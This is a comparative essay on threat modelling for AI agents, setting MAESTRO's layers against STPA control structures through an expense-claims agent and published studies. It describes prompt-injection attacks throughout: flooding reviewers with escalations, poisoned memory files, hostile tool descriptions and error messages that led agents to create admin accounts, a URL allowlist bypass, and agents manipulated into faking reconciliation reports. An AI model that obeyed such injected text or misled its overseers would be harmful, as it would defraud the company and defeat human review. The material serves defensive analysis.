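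In OWASP's example of overwhelmed reviewers (T10), an attacker uses a prompt injection to escalate thousands of low-priority requests. Reviewing 3,000 requests for two minutes each would take the approver 100 hours. Agentic Threat Modeling assigns its general pattern for this problem to layers 5 and 7. OWASP's recommended measures include ranking requests by risk, limiting notifications, sharing the work among reviewers, giving reviewers short AI-written explanations, and looking for requests that a reviewer first refused and later approved under suspicious conditions.

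The control structure shows two unsafe control actions by different controllers. The agent escalates routine claims to an approver whose queue is full, and the approver approves a false claim. The company could address the first by limiting escalations based on how many claims the approver can examine in a day, holding the rest, and alerting the finance manager when the queue grows. But valid claims would wait too, and an attacker could use the limit to delay everyone's expenses, so the company has to decide whether it prefers late payments to fraudulent ones.

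The diagram also shows a possible problem with the AI-written explanations. If the expense agent writes them, the approver's view of each claim comes from the component she is supposed to supervise, and a prompt injection could alter both the decision and the explanation. A short summary would save her time, but she also needs the receipt and the relevant rule directly from the claims system. OWASP's measures are more complete than those the 24 cells suggest, but the control structure helps to show which measures could weaken others.

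### A second payment and an old policy

The next two problems involve no attacker. In one, the agent requests a $180 payment and the bank transfers the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The payment tool returns "timed out", so the agent tries again, and the employee receives $360.

An agent with a better model wouldn't necessarily avoid this. The tool returns the same message whether the connection drops before or after the bank receives the request, so the agent can't tell whether it should retry. If a rule forbade retrying, some employees would never get their money. The payment row of the table lists both errors, the missing payment under "not given" and the duplicate under "given", so an analyst who fills in the row has to find a fix that deals with both.

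The usual engineering solution is for the payment system to reject a second payment with the same claim number. The agent can then retry safely, as long as the system stores the number for long enough. If the system deletes it after a day, an agent that retries on Monday after a failure on Friday could still pay twice.

The layered model's published list has an entry that comes close. Elevate Consult describes how agents can fall out of sync and hold inconsistent views of the same object, which leads to conflicting actions. An analyst could extend this to one agent and one bank, but would have to think of retries and payments independently because the entry doesn't mention them.

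A missing reply can also leave an employee unpaid. The agent asks for a receipt and hears nothing, perhaps because the employee lost it or the request went to an old address. If the agent waits indefinitely, a valid claim stays open, and nobody has made a mistake that would appear in a log. The published threats about delay involve an attacker who disrupts the workflow or overloads the agent. The first cell in the "approve" row comes close to this case, and the feedback column shows that silence has several possible meanings. The agent could send a reminder after a week and pass the claim to the approver after two weeks.

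The other problem that doesn't involve an attacker is an out-of-date policy. In Elevate Consult's example, the company stops reimbursing alcohol, but the searchable database still holds the old rule, so the agent keeps approving claims that include alcohol. The guide calls this semantic drift and puts it in layer 2. The name is slightly misleading, since the meaning of the old rule hasn't changed and the problem is that nobody updated the database when the policy changed.

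The layered analysis found this problem without a control structure, which counts in its favour. An analyst who used only OWASP's T1 to T15 would probably have missed it, as MAESTRO points out. The natural fix in layer 2 is to update the database whenever the policy changes.

That fix covers only one place where the old rule may survive. The agent may also have saved a note that wine with a client dinner is acceptable, or have dozens of approved dinners in memory as examples. In each case, the control structure shows that the finance manager sets the policy but gets no confirmation that the agent is using it. The company could attach a version number to each policy and have the software record which version it supplied for each decision. It could also block any approval based on a rule that isn't in that version. The manager would then learn of an outdated rule from the first affected claim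 instead of the annual audit.

Version numbers wouldn't reveal every error. In another of MAESTRO's findings, the software applies a default policy instead of the one for the employee's department. The default policy may well be up to date, so the record would also need to show whose policy was applied.

### An infected container and a stolen key

The layered model better covers the software and machines that run the agent. Suppose an attacker adds malicious code to a library in the company's container image, the file used to start the agent's container. Huang's list for layer 4 includes infected images, so an analyst using it will ask where the image comes from and who can change it. The December edition of OWASP's catalogue also covers poisoned build environments, under supply chain compromise. Its mitigations include digital signatures on components, a full list of what each component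 contains, and isolated environments for running agents.

The control structure shows the agent as one box. An analyst who asks whether an adversary could change how the agent decides will answer yes, and may write "malicious software makes the agent approve false claims". That is correct but too general to help the engineers find the cause. The diagram does help them decide where to run the software that checks claims against the policy. If it runs in the same container as the agent, the malicious code could disable it, so it belongs on a separate machine. To reach this conclusion, the analyst needs the control structure, which shows the check, and the layer 4 inventory, which lists the machine it runs on.

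A stolen payment key is a similar case. In MAESTRO's version, somebody commits the credentials for the agent's service account (an account used by software rather than a person) to a code repository. As Elevate Consult points out, a thief can then use the account to reach the company's finance system without compromising the agent. OWASP's December edition extended T9 to cover the theft of an agent's permanent identity because such a thief also bypasses the agent's conversation and all the safeguards attached to it.

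None of the 24 cells covers this theft, because the agent issues no command. The payment system receives an order that no controller on the diagram sent. The fourth step of STPA can cover such cases, but the analyst has to examine the payment system's inputs and ask who else could send it orders. Layer 4 explicitly lists exposed credentials. The engineers can scan the code for keys, store them separately and replace them regularly.

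The control structure adds a way to notice the theft. The finance manager's feedback in the table consists of a monthly report, logs and complaints, none of which would quickly reveal a payment that no claim explains. A daily comparison of the bank's record of payments with the list of approved claims would reveal it. The comparison would also catch the duplicate payment of $180, though not a false claim that the agent had approved. It has to use the bank's own record because an attacker could manipulate agents into producing fake reconciliation reports that hide unauthorised withdrawals, as in one of OWASP's nine examples.

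Elevate Consult also describes an attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent's framework to gain access to the finance system, then initiates fraudulent payments because the company hasn't properly separated the parts of its network. The control structure has no way to represent the network, so nothing in it would prompt an analyst to check for this weakness.

### The two analyses compared

In the table below, "found" means that the published lists or the routine steps of the method lead to the problem. "With prompting" means that the analyst has to ask an extra question that the method allows but doesn't require.

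| Problem | Layers | Control structure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns to accept false claims (T1) | Found | Found |
| The agent emails customer records to an attacker (T2) | Found | Missed until the analyst adds the commands |
| The approver has too many requests (T10) | Found | Found |
| The policy changes but the agent keeps the old rule | Found, but not with T1 to T15 alone | Found |
| Two identical claims get different decisions | Found | With prompting |
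| An attacker infects the container image | Found | With prompting |
| A thief uses the payment key | Found | With prompting |
| An intruder crosses a poorly separated network | Found | Missed |
| The agent pays twice after a lost confirmation | With prompting | Found |
| A temporary exception stays in memory | With prompting | Found |
| A valid claim waits indefinitely | Missed, unless an attacker causes the delay | Found |

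In the row on identical claims, an analyst using the control structure considers each decision in its own context. If a claim is borderline, approving it and flagging it may both be acceptable, so neither is an unsafe control action, even if two employees with the same receipt get different answers. To catch this inconsistency, the analyst would have to name unfair treatment as a loss. MAESTRO also covers the possibility that somebody could exploit the inconsistency. If a false claim has a one in ten chance of approval each time, and the attempts are independent, a person who submits it ten times has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The analyst using the control structure could cover this with another unsafe control action, in which the agent approves a claim after the agent or the approver has refused the same receipt.

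The layers found eight of the eleven problems and the control structure found six, but these totals mean little because each model found every problem that came from its own analysis. The layers found all of the first eight rows, which come from published lists that are part of the layered method or that its users work with. The control structure found all of the last three, which come from the 24 cells and the feedback table.

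The results are more informative when each model is tested on problems that came from the other. Analysis with the control structure found three of the eight problems from the published lists, three more with prompting, and missed two. The two it missed involve two tools and a network that weren't on the diagram. Analysis with the layers found none of the three problems from the control structure without prompting. In all three, every component works as designed, but an action is missing, repeated or out of date. Three problems are too few to support a percentage.

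One example by one author proves little. That author drew the control structure knowing which threats it would have to handle and having seen OWASP's and MAESTRO's findings, so the 24 cells weren't an independent attempt. The choice of commands also affected the result. If "send email" had been on the diagram from the start, the control structure analysis would have revealed the leak of customer records. If approval and payment had been a single command, as in the published walkthrough, the double payment would have been much easier to overlook.

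## What trials show and how the two models can be combined

No published study seems to compare a layered threat model with STPA on the same agent, so the closest evidence comes from studies of one or the other. The studies of layered models cover AI agents, while the controlled comparisons of STPA cover cars, trains and aircraft.

### MAESTRO on three kinds of agent

*Securing Agentic AI* describes a working prototype of an agent that records network traffic, looks for attacks and reports to an engineer through a dashboard. The researchers listed ten threats and assigned them to MAESTRO's layers. They scored each threat by multiplying ratings from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, and then tested two of the ten.

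In one test, researchers replayed a recorded denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets a second. The time between dashboard updates rose from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13. (Elsewhere the paper gives a thirteenfold increase, which is probably a slip.) In the other test, they added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. A tuning module uses this file to decide how long to record suspicious traffic. With a genuine history it chose 34 seconds, for example, but with the false records it chose much longer times, and the recordings became so large that detection slowed down. Corrupting the agent's memory therefore had much the same effect as flooding it with traffic, without any change to the program.

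The layers probably didn't produce these findings. The researchers first listed the ten threats under labels such as "memory" and "planning", which aren't among MAESTRO's seven layers, and added the layer numbers afterwards. The scores didn't predict the results well. Poisoning of the agent's stored knowledge scored 9, tied for the lowest of the ten, because the researchers gave it the lowest grade for exploitability, but after the test they described it as a low-effort attack. If they had raised its exploitability to 3, it would have scored 27 and tied for first place.

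Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, examined Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. They sorted its parts into the seven layers and described how a prompt injection could pass through all of them, from a web page to the model, the browser, the logs and the stored passwords. They also read the source code and found two serious flaws.

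Users can restrict Browser Use to a list of allowed websites, but its address check used only the part before the first colon. A web address can include a user name and password before the site's name, so an attacker could put an allowed site's name in place of the user name and send the agent to a different site. Mudryi and colleagues rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10, and it is listed in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The other flaw, which they rated 8.8, lets an attacker steal login details through prompt injection. Browser Use shows the model placeholders instead of passwords and fills in the real ones afterwards, so a hijacked agent could give away a password the model has never seen.

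The layers pointed the team to the right area, since their inventory puts lists of allowed sites and stored passwords in layer 6. But the team had to read the code to find that the check split the address in the wrong place. A control structure wouldn't have shown this bug either, but it might have revealed a related problem. The team suspected that the site list was meant to back up the password mechanism but found no code connecting them. An analyst who drew both as controllers would have a reason to ask how the password mechanism determines which site the agent is visiting.

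Felendler and colleagues, who studied agents that write programs to call their tools, tested four of their sixteen classes of attack. They built a server that manages access to doors and made one part of it hostile at a time:

| What the attacker controlled | What the agent did | Designs affected |
|---|---|---|
| The name and description of a file that the agent read while looking for tools | Reversed the user's question about door C and returned the wrong people | Both the step-by-step design and the one that writes programs |
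| A tool description with an instruction that broke the database connection | Kept rewriting and rerunning its program without finishing | Both |
| A tool that returned another person's passkey | Listed the wrong person's doors | Only the design that writes programs |
| An error message with hidden instructions | Created an administrator account with full access | Only the design that writes programs |

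The attacks worked about equally well on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both of which newer models have since replaced. The team's defences blocked all four attacks in every trial, but the team didn't test the defences against attackers who knew about them and adapted.

The team tested four attacks, one from each of four stages in the agent's work. These attacks belong to layers 1, 2, 3 and 7, but a summary table in the paper shows experimental evidence for six of the seven layers, including 5 and 6. Including layer 5 is defensible, because the attack through an error message used a feedback path that the team assigns to that layer. Including layer 6 is harder to justify, because the team tested none of its three classes of attack. The table therefore makes the testing look broader than it was.

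In all three studies, the layers helped the researchers organise the threats and remember which components to examine. None of the studies had a second group analyse the same agent without layers, so it is unknown how many findings the analysts would have missed without them. The payments study's comparison with an automated STRIDE tool doesn't settle this either.

### STPA against older methods

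*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. FMEA starts from each component and identifies how it could fail and what the effects would be.

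The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, 16 on master's courses and five in the last year of a bachelor's degree, into three groups of seven. The students used paper templates and step-by-step instructions to analyse the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warnings. The researchers counted the different safety requirements each method produced, measured the time it took, and compared how applicable, understandable and easy to use the methods were.

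The researchers had predicted that STPA would do better on all five measures. It produced more distinct requirements than the other two methods, but it took inexperienced analysts longer, and the other three measures showed no statistically significant difference. With only 21 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in ease of use. The count of requirements also doesn't show whether the extra ones were important.

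Other researchers found less difference between the methods. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't react, then compared the results with an earlier STPA analysis of the same system. They concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". This was a qualitative case study, and its lead author had also led the STPA analysis, so the earlier findings may have influenced the later ones.

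Sulaman and colleagues also used a broad version of FMEA that covered software defects, communication between components, timing, and an attacker who poses as a measuring device. A component-based method may therefore match STPA if its users add the right questions, and the same could be true of MAESTRO.

FMEA is the closest of these older methods to a layered threat model, because both have analysts go through a list of components. But FMEA analysts have to work out how each component could fail, whereas MAESTRO gives them published threats and a separate step for threats that cross layers. A poor result for FMEA is therefore weak evidence about MAESTRO.

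The systems are also very different from AI agents. A train door controller has a few commands, such as opening and closing the door, and its software follows fixed rules. A coding agent may be able to run any program it writes and may respond differently to the same input. The students in Stuttgart had complete descriptions of how the systems should function, which a team building an agent may not have. The experiment gives some reason to expect that beginners using STPA on an agent would list more requirements and take longer, but it doesn't show how large either difference would be.

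The studies that apply STPA to agents had no comparison group. Carlucci and colleagues found plausible problems, such as an engineer who stops a coding agent only after it has refused several commands, but an analyst using layers might have found them too. Doshi and colleagues derived rules on tool calls from losses but did not compare the result with any layered analysis.

### Would another analyst get the same result?

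*Securing Agentic AI* offers an accidental test of repeatability. The paper assigns the ten threats to layers twice, once in an initial mapping and again in the table of risk scores. The main layer is different for four of them:

| Threat | Main layer in the initial mapping | Main layer in the risk table |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation (renamed in the risk table) | 7 | 3 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 1 | 3 |
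| Supply chain compromise | 6 | 2 |
| Multi-agent exploitation | 7 | 3 |

These are differences within one paper by one team, so separate teams could well disagree more often.

The comparisons of STPA with older methods don't settle how much its results vary between analysts. Studies of language models that perform parts of STPA give rough, indirect evidence. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a combination.

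With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of that range may come from differences between the systems. Measuring agreement between models was harder than the researchers expected. The tool first compared identifiers, so two models that used different names for the same controller appeared to disagree completely. Comparing the words in each entry fixed this, and comparing the entries' meanings raised measured agreement by another 43 to 61 percentage points for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. People comparing human analysts would also have to decide when two differently worded findings are the same.

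The choice of model also affects the results. The researchers had written 29 rules for their tool and checked whether it would arrive at the same rules by analysing its own design. Two strong models together recovered 18 of the 21 rules about the content of an analysis and all eight about how the tool should be governed. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The researchers also report that an impressive earlier result disappeared when they repeated it with fixed settings. Teams that use a model for STPA should therefore record the model and settings, and treat a single run as one analyst's opinion.

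### Time, training and machine help

STPA can produce up to 400 entries for a system with 20 control actions. Assuming each takes five minutes to review, all 400 would take about 33 hours. The fifty threats on Huang's original MAESTRO lists would take a little over four hours at the same speed, not counting the search for threats that cross layers. This difference helps explain why a team in a hurry might choose the lists.

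Language models can write the entries quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* tests this on the aircraft brake example in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. The researchers gave GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful. The researchers report that earlier studies found about half or fewer of such outputs correct.

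At most 27 of the 50 loss scenarios were useful for analysing the aircraft, fewer than the reviewers marked as useful. The list of hazards included some that the handbook takes from other systems, and 22 of the scenarios were about those. One described a communication error that prevented a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers still marked all 22 as correct and useful.

The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the example during training, as the researchers acknowledge. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the study didn't measure what the model left out. In a hazard analysis, a missing scenario is usually worse than a wrong one, which a reviewer can delete. Using a model therefore saves time on writing, but people still have to check the entries and look for gaps. Both tasks are difficult for people who have never done an STPA analysis.

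### A combined procedure

An analyst can use a control structure to decide which commands and reports matter, then use layers to look for the causes of a problem. Nobody appears to have published or tested this combination, so the procedure below is a proposal. It uses the network-monitoring agent as an example, with some invented details.

1. Define the losses and hazards. The company might want to avoid damage from an attack that it discovers too late, and the exposure of recorded traffic. The hazards would be that the engineer lacks up-to-date information about an attack, and that outsiders can reach the recordings.
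2. Draw the control structure. The engineer can accept or override the agent's decisions. The agent starts recordings, and the tuning module sets their length. The history file gives feedback to the module, and the dashboard gives feedback to the engineer.
3. Consider the four types of unsafe control action for each command. For example, the module might set a long recording time when no serious attack is under way. Detection would then fall behind, and the engineer would lack up-to-date information.
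4. List the components behind each controller, command and feedback path, and write down their layers. The history file belongs to layer 2, for instance, and the server that stores it to layer 4.
5. Go through the threat lists for those layers. For each entry, ask whether it could cause the unsafe control action, or make the system carry out a safe command badly. Then ask whether the same thing could happen without an attacker.
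6. Examine every threat that doesn't fit anywhere on the control structure.
7. Change the design and repeat the analysis. Hong and colleagues likewise repeat STPA with the modified control structure, because a new safeguard may bring new commands and new ways to fail.

The result is a two-way table, with a row for each unsafe control action and a column for each layer. Here is the row for a recording time that is too long, turned on its side to make it easier to read:

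| Layer | Component | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model that interprets traffic | It mistakes a nightly backup for an attack, and the agent saves this in its history |
| 2. Data operations | The history file | An attacker adds false records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The tuning module | A malicious library update lengthens every recording |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server that stores the file | Another program on the server changes the file |
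| 5. Evaluation and observability | The dashboard | It doesn't show recording times, so the engineer doesn't correct them |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rights to the file | Too many accounts have permission to change it |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The network outside the agent | Somebody sends harmless traffic that looks like an attack, and the agent records it as genuine |

The test in *Securing Agentic AI* covered only the cause in layer 2. The cause in layer 7 may be easier for an attacker to bring about, since it wouldn't require access to the file, and the cause in layer 1 doesn't require an attacker. A real attack could have the same effect if its records stayed in the file for months after the danger had passed.

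A maximum recording time, enforced by separate software, would limit the damage from all seven causes. But the analyst also has to check this fix against the four types, because a recording that stops too soon could miss a slow attack. The agent could instead start analysing the traffic before the recording ends.

The table is also useful when read by layer. The layer 2 column would show the data team every unsafe control action that a corrupted history file could cause. If the file also influenced which alerts reached the engineer, the team would have a stronger reason to protect it.

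### Threats that fit nowhere

Step 6 matters because the control structure may be incomplete. Data theft, listed under layer 2, leads to one of the hazards, but no command in the example gives anyone access to the recordings. The analyst should identify what grants that access and add it to the structure as a controller.

Cryptomining, listed under layer 4, belongs with the feedback to the engineer, alongside the denial-of-service attack that the researchers tested. A program that uses the server's processors to earn cryptocurrency doesn't change the agent's commands, but it could delay the dashboard's updates.

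Theft of the language model may not lead to any loss on the list. If the company rents the model from a vendor, the analyst can record that as the reason and move on. If the company trained the model on its own data, the analyst should add theft of that data as a loss and go back to step 1. Either way, the analyst should write down the decision so that a colleague can challenge it later.

Some rows of the table will have no matching threat in any published list. For example, the agent may be designed to report an attack only after the recording has finished. This delay is still dangerous, so the analyst should keep the row and look for a fix.

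The whole procedure will take longer than either method alone. A team with little time could do steps 4 and 5 only for the unsafe control actions that lead to the worst losses. It should still do step 6 for all the threats, because it will notice missing controllers and losses in that step.

### What others have combined

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for governing agents that uses MAESTRO to map risks, two scoring systems to rank them, and a red-teaming guide to manage them. All calls to outside systems pass through one gateway, and a supervising agent can shut down other agents. An analyst using STPA would draw the gateway and the supervising agent as controllers, but Huang and colleagues organise the platform's parts by layer. They describe their choice of methods as a hypothesis.

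Bishop Fox pairs MAESTRO with STRIDE rather than STPA. STPA-SafeSec is closer to step 4 because it maps a control structure to real components. It doesn't use MAESTRO's layers or threat lists, but its users could probably add them.

To test the combined procedure, researchers could give several teams the same documents about one agent with known faults planted in it. Some teams would use MAESTRO with a data-flow diagram, some would use STPA, and others would use both. All the teams should have the same number of hours, because otherwise those using both methods might find more faults by working longer. Reviewers who didn't know which method a team had used would decide which findings were correct and which were duplicates. The planted faults should include some that can occur without an attacker and some in components that the documents mention only briefly.
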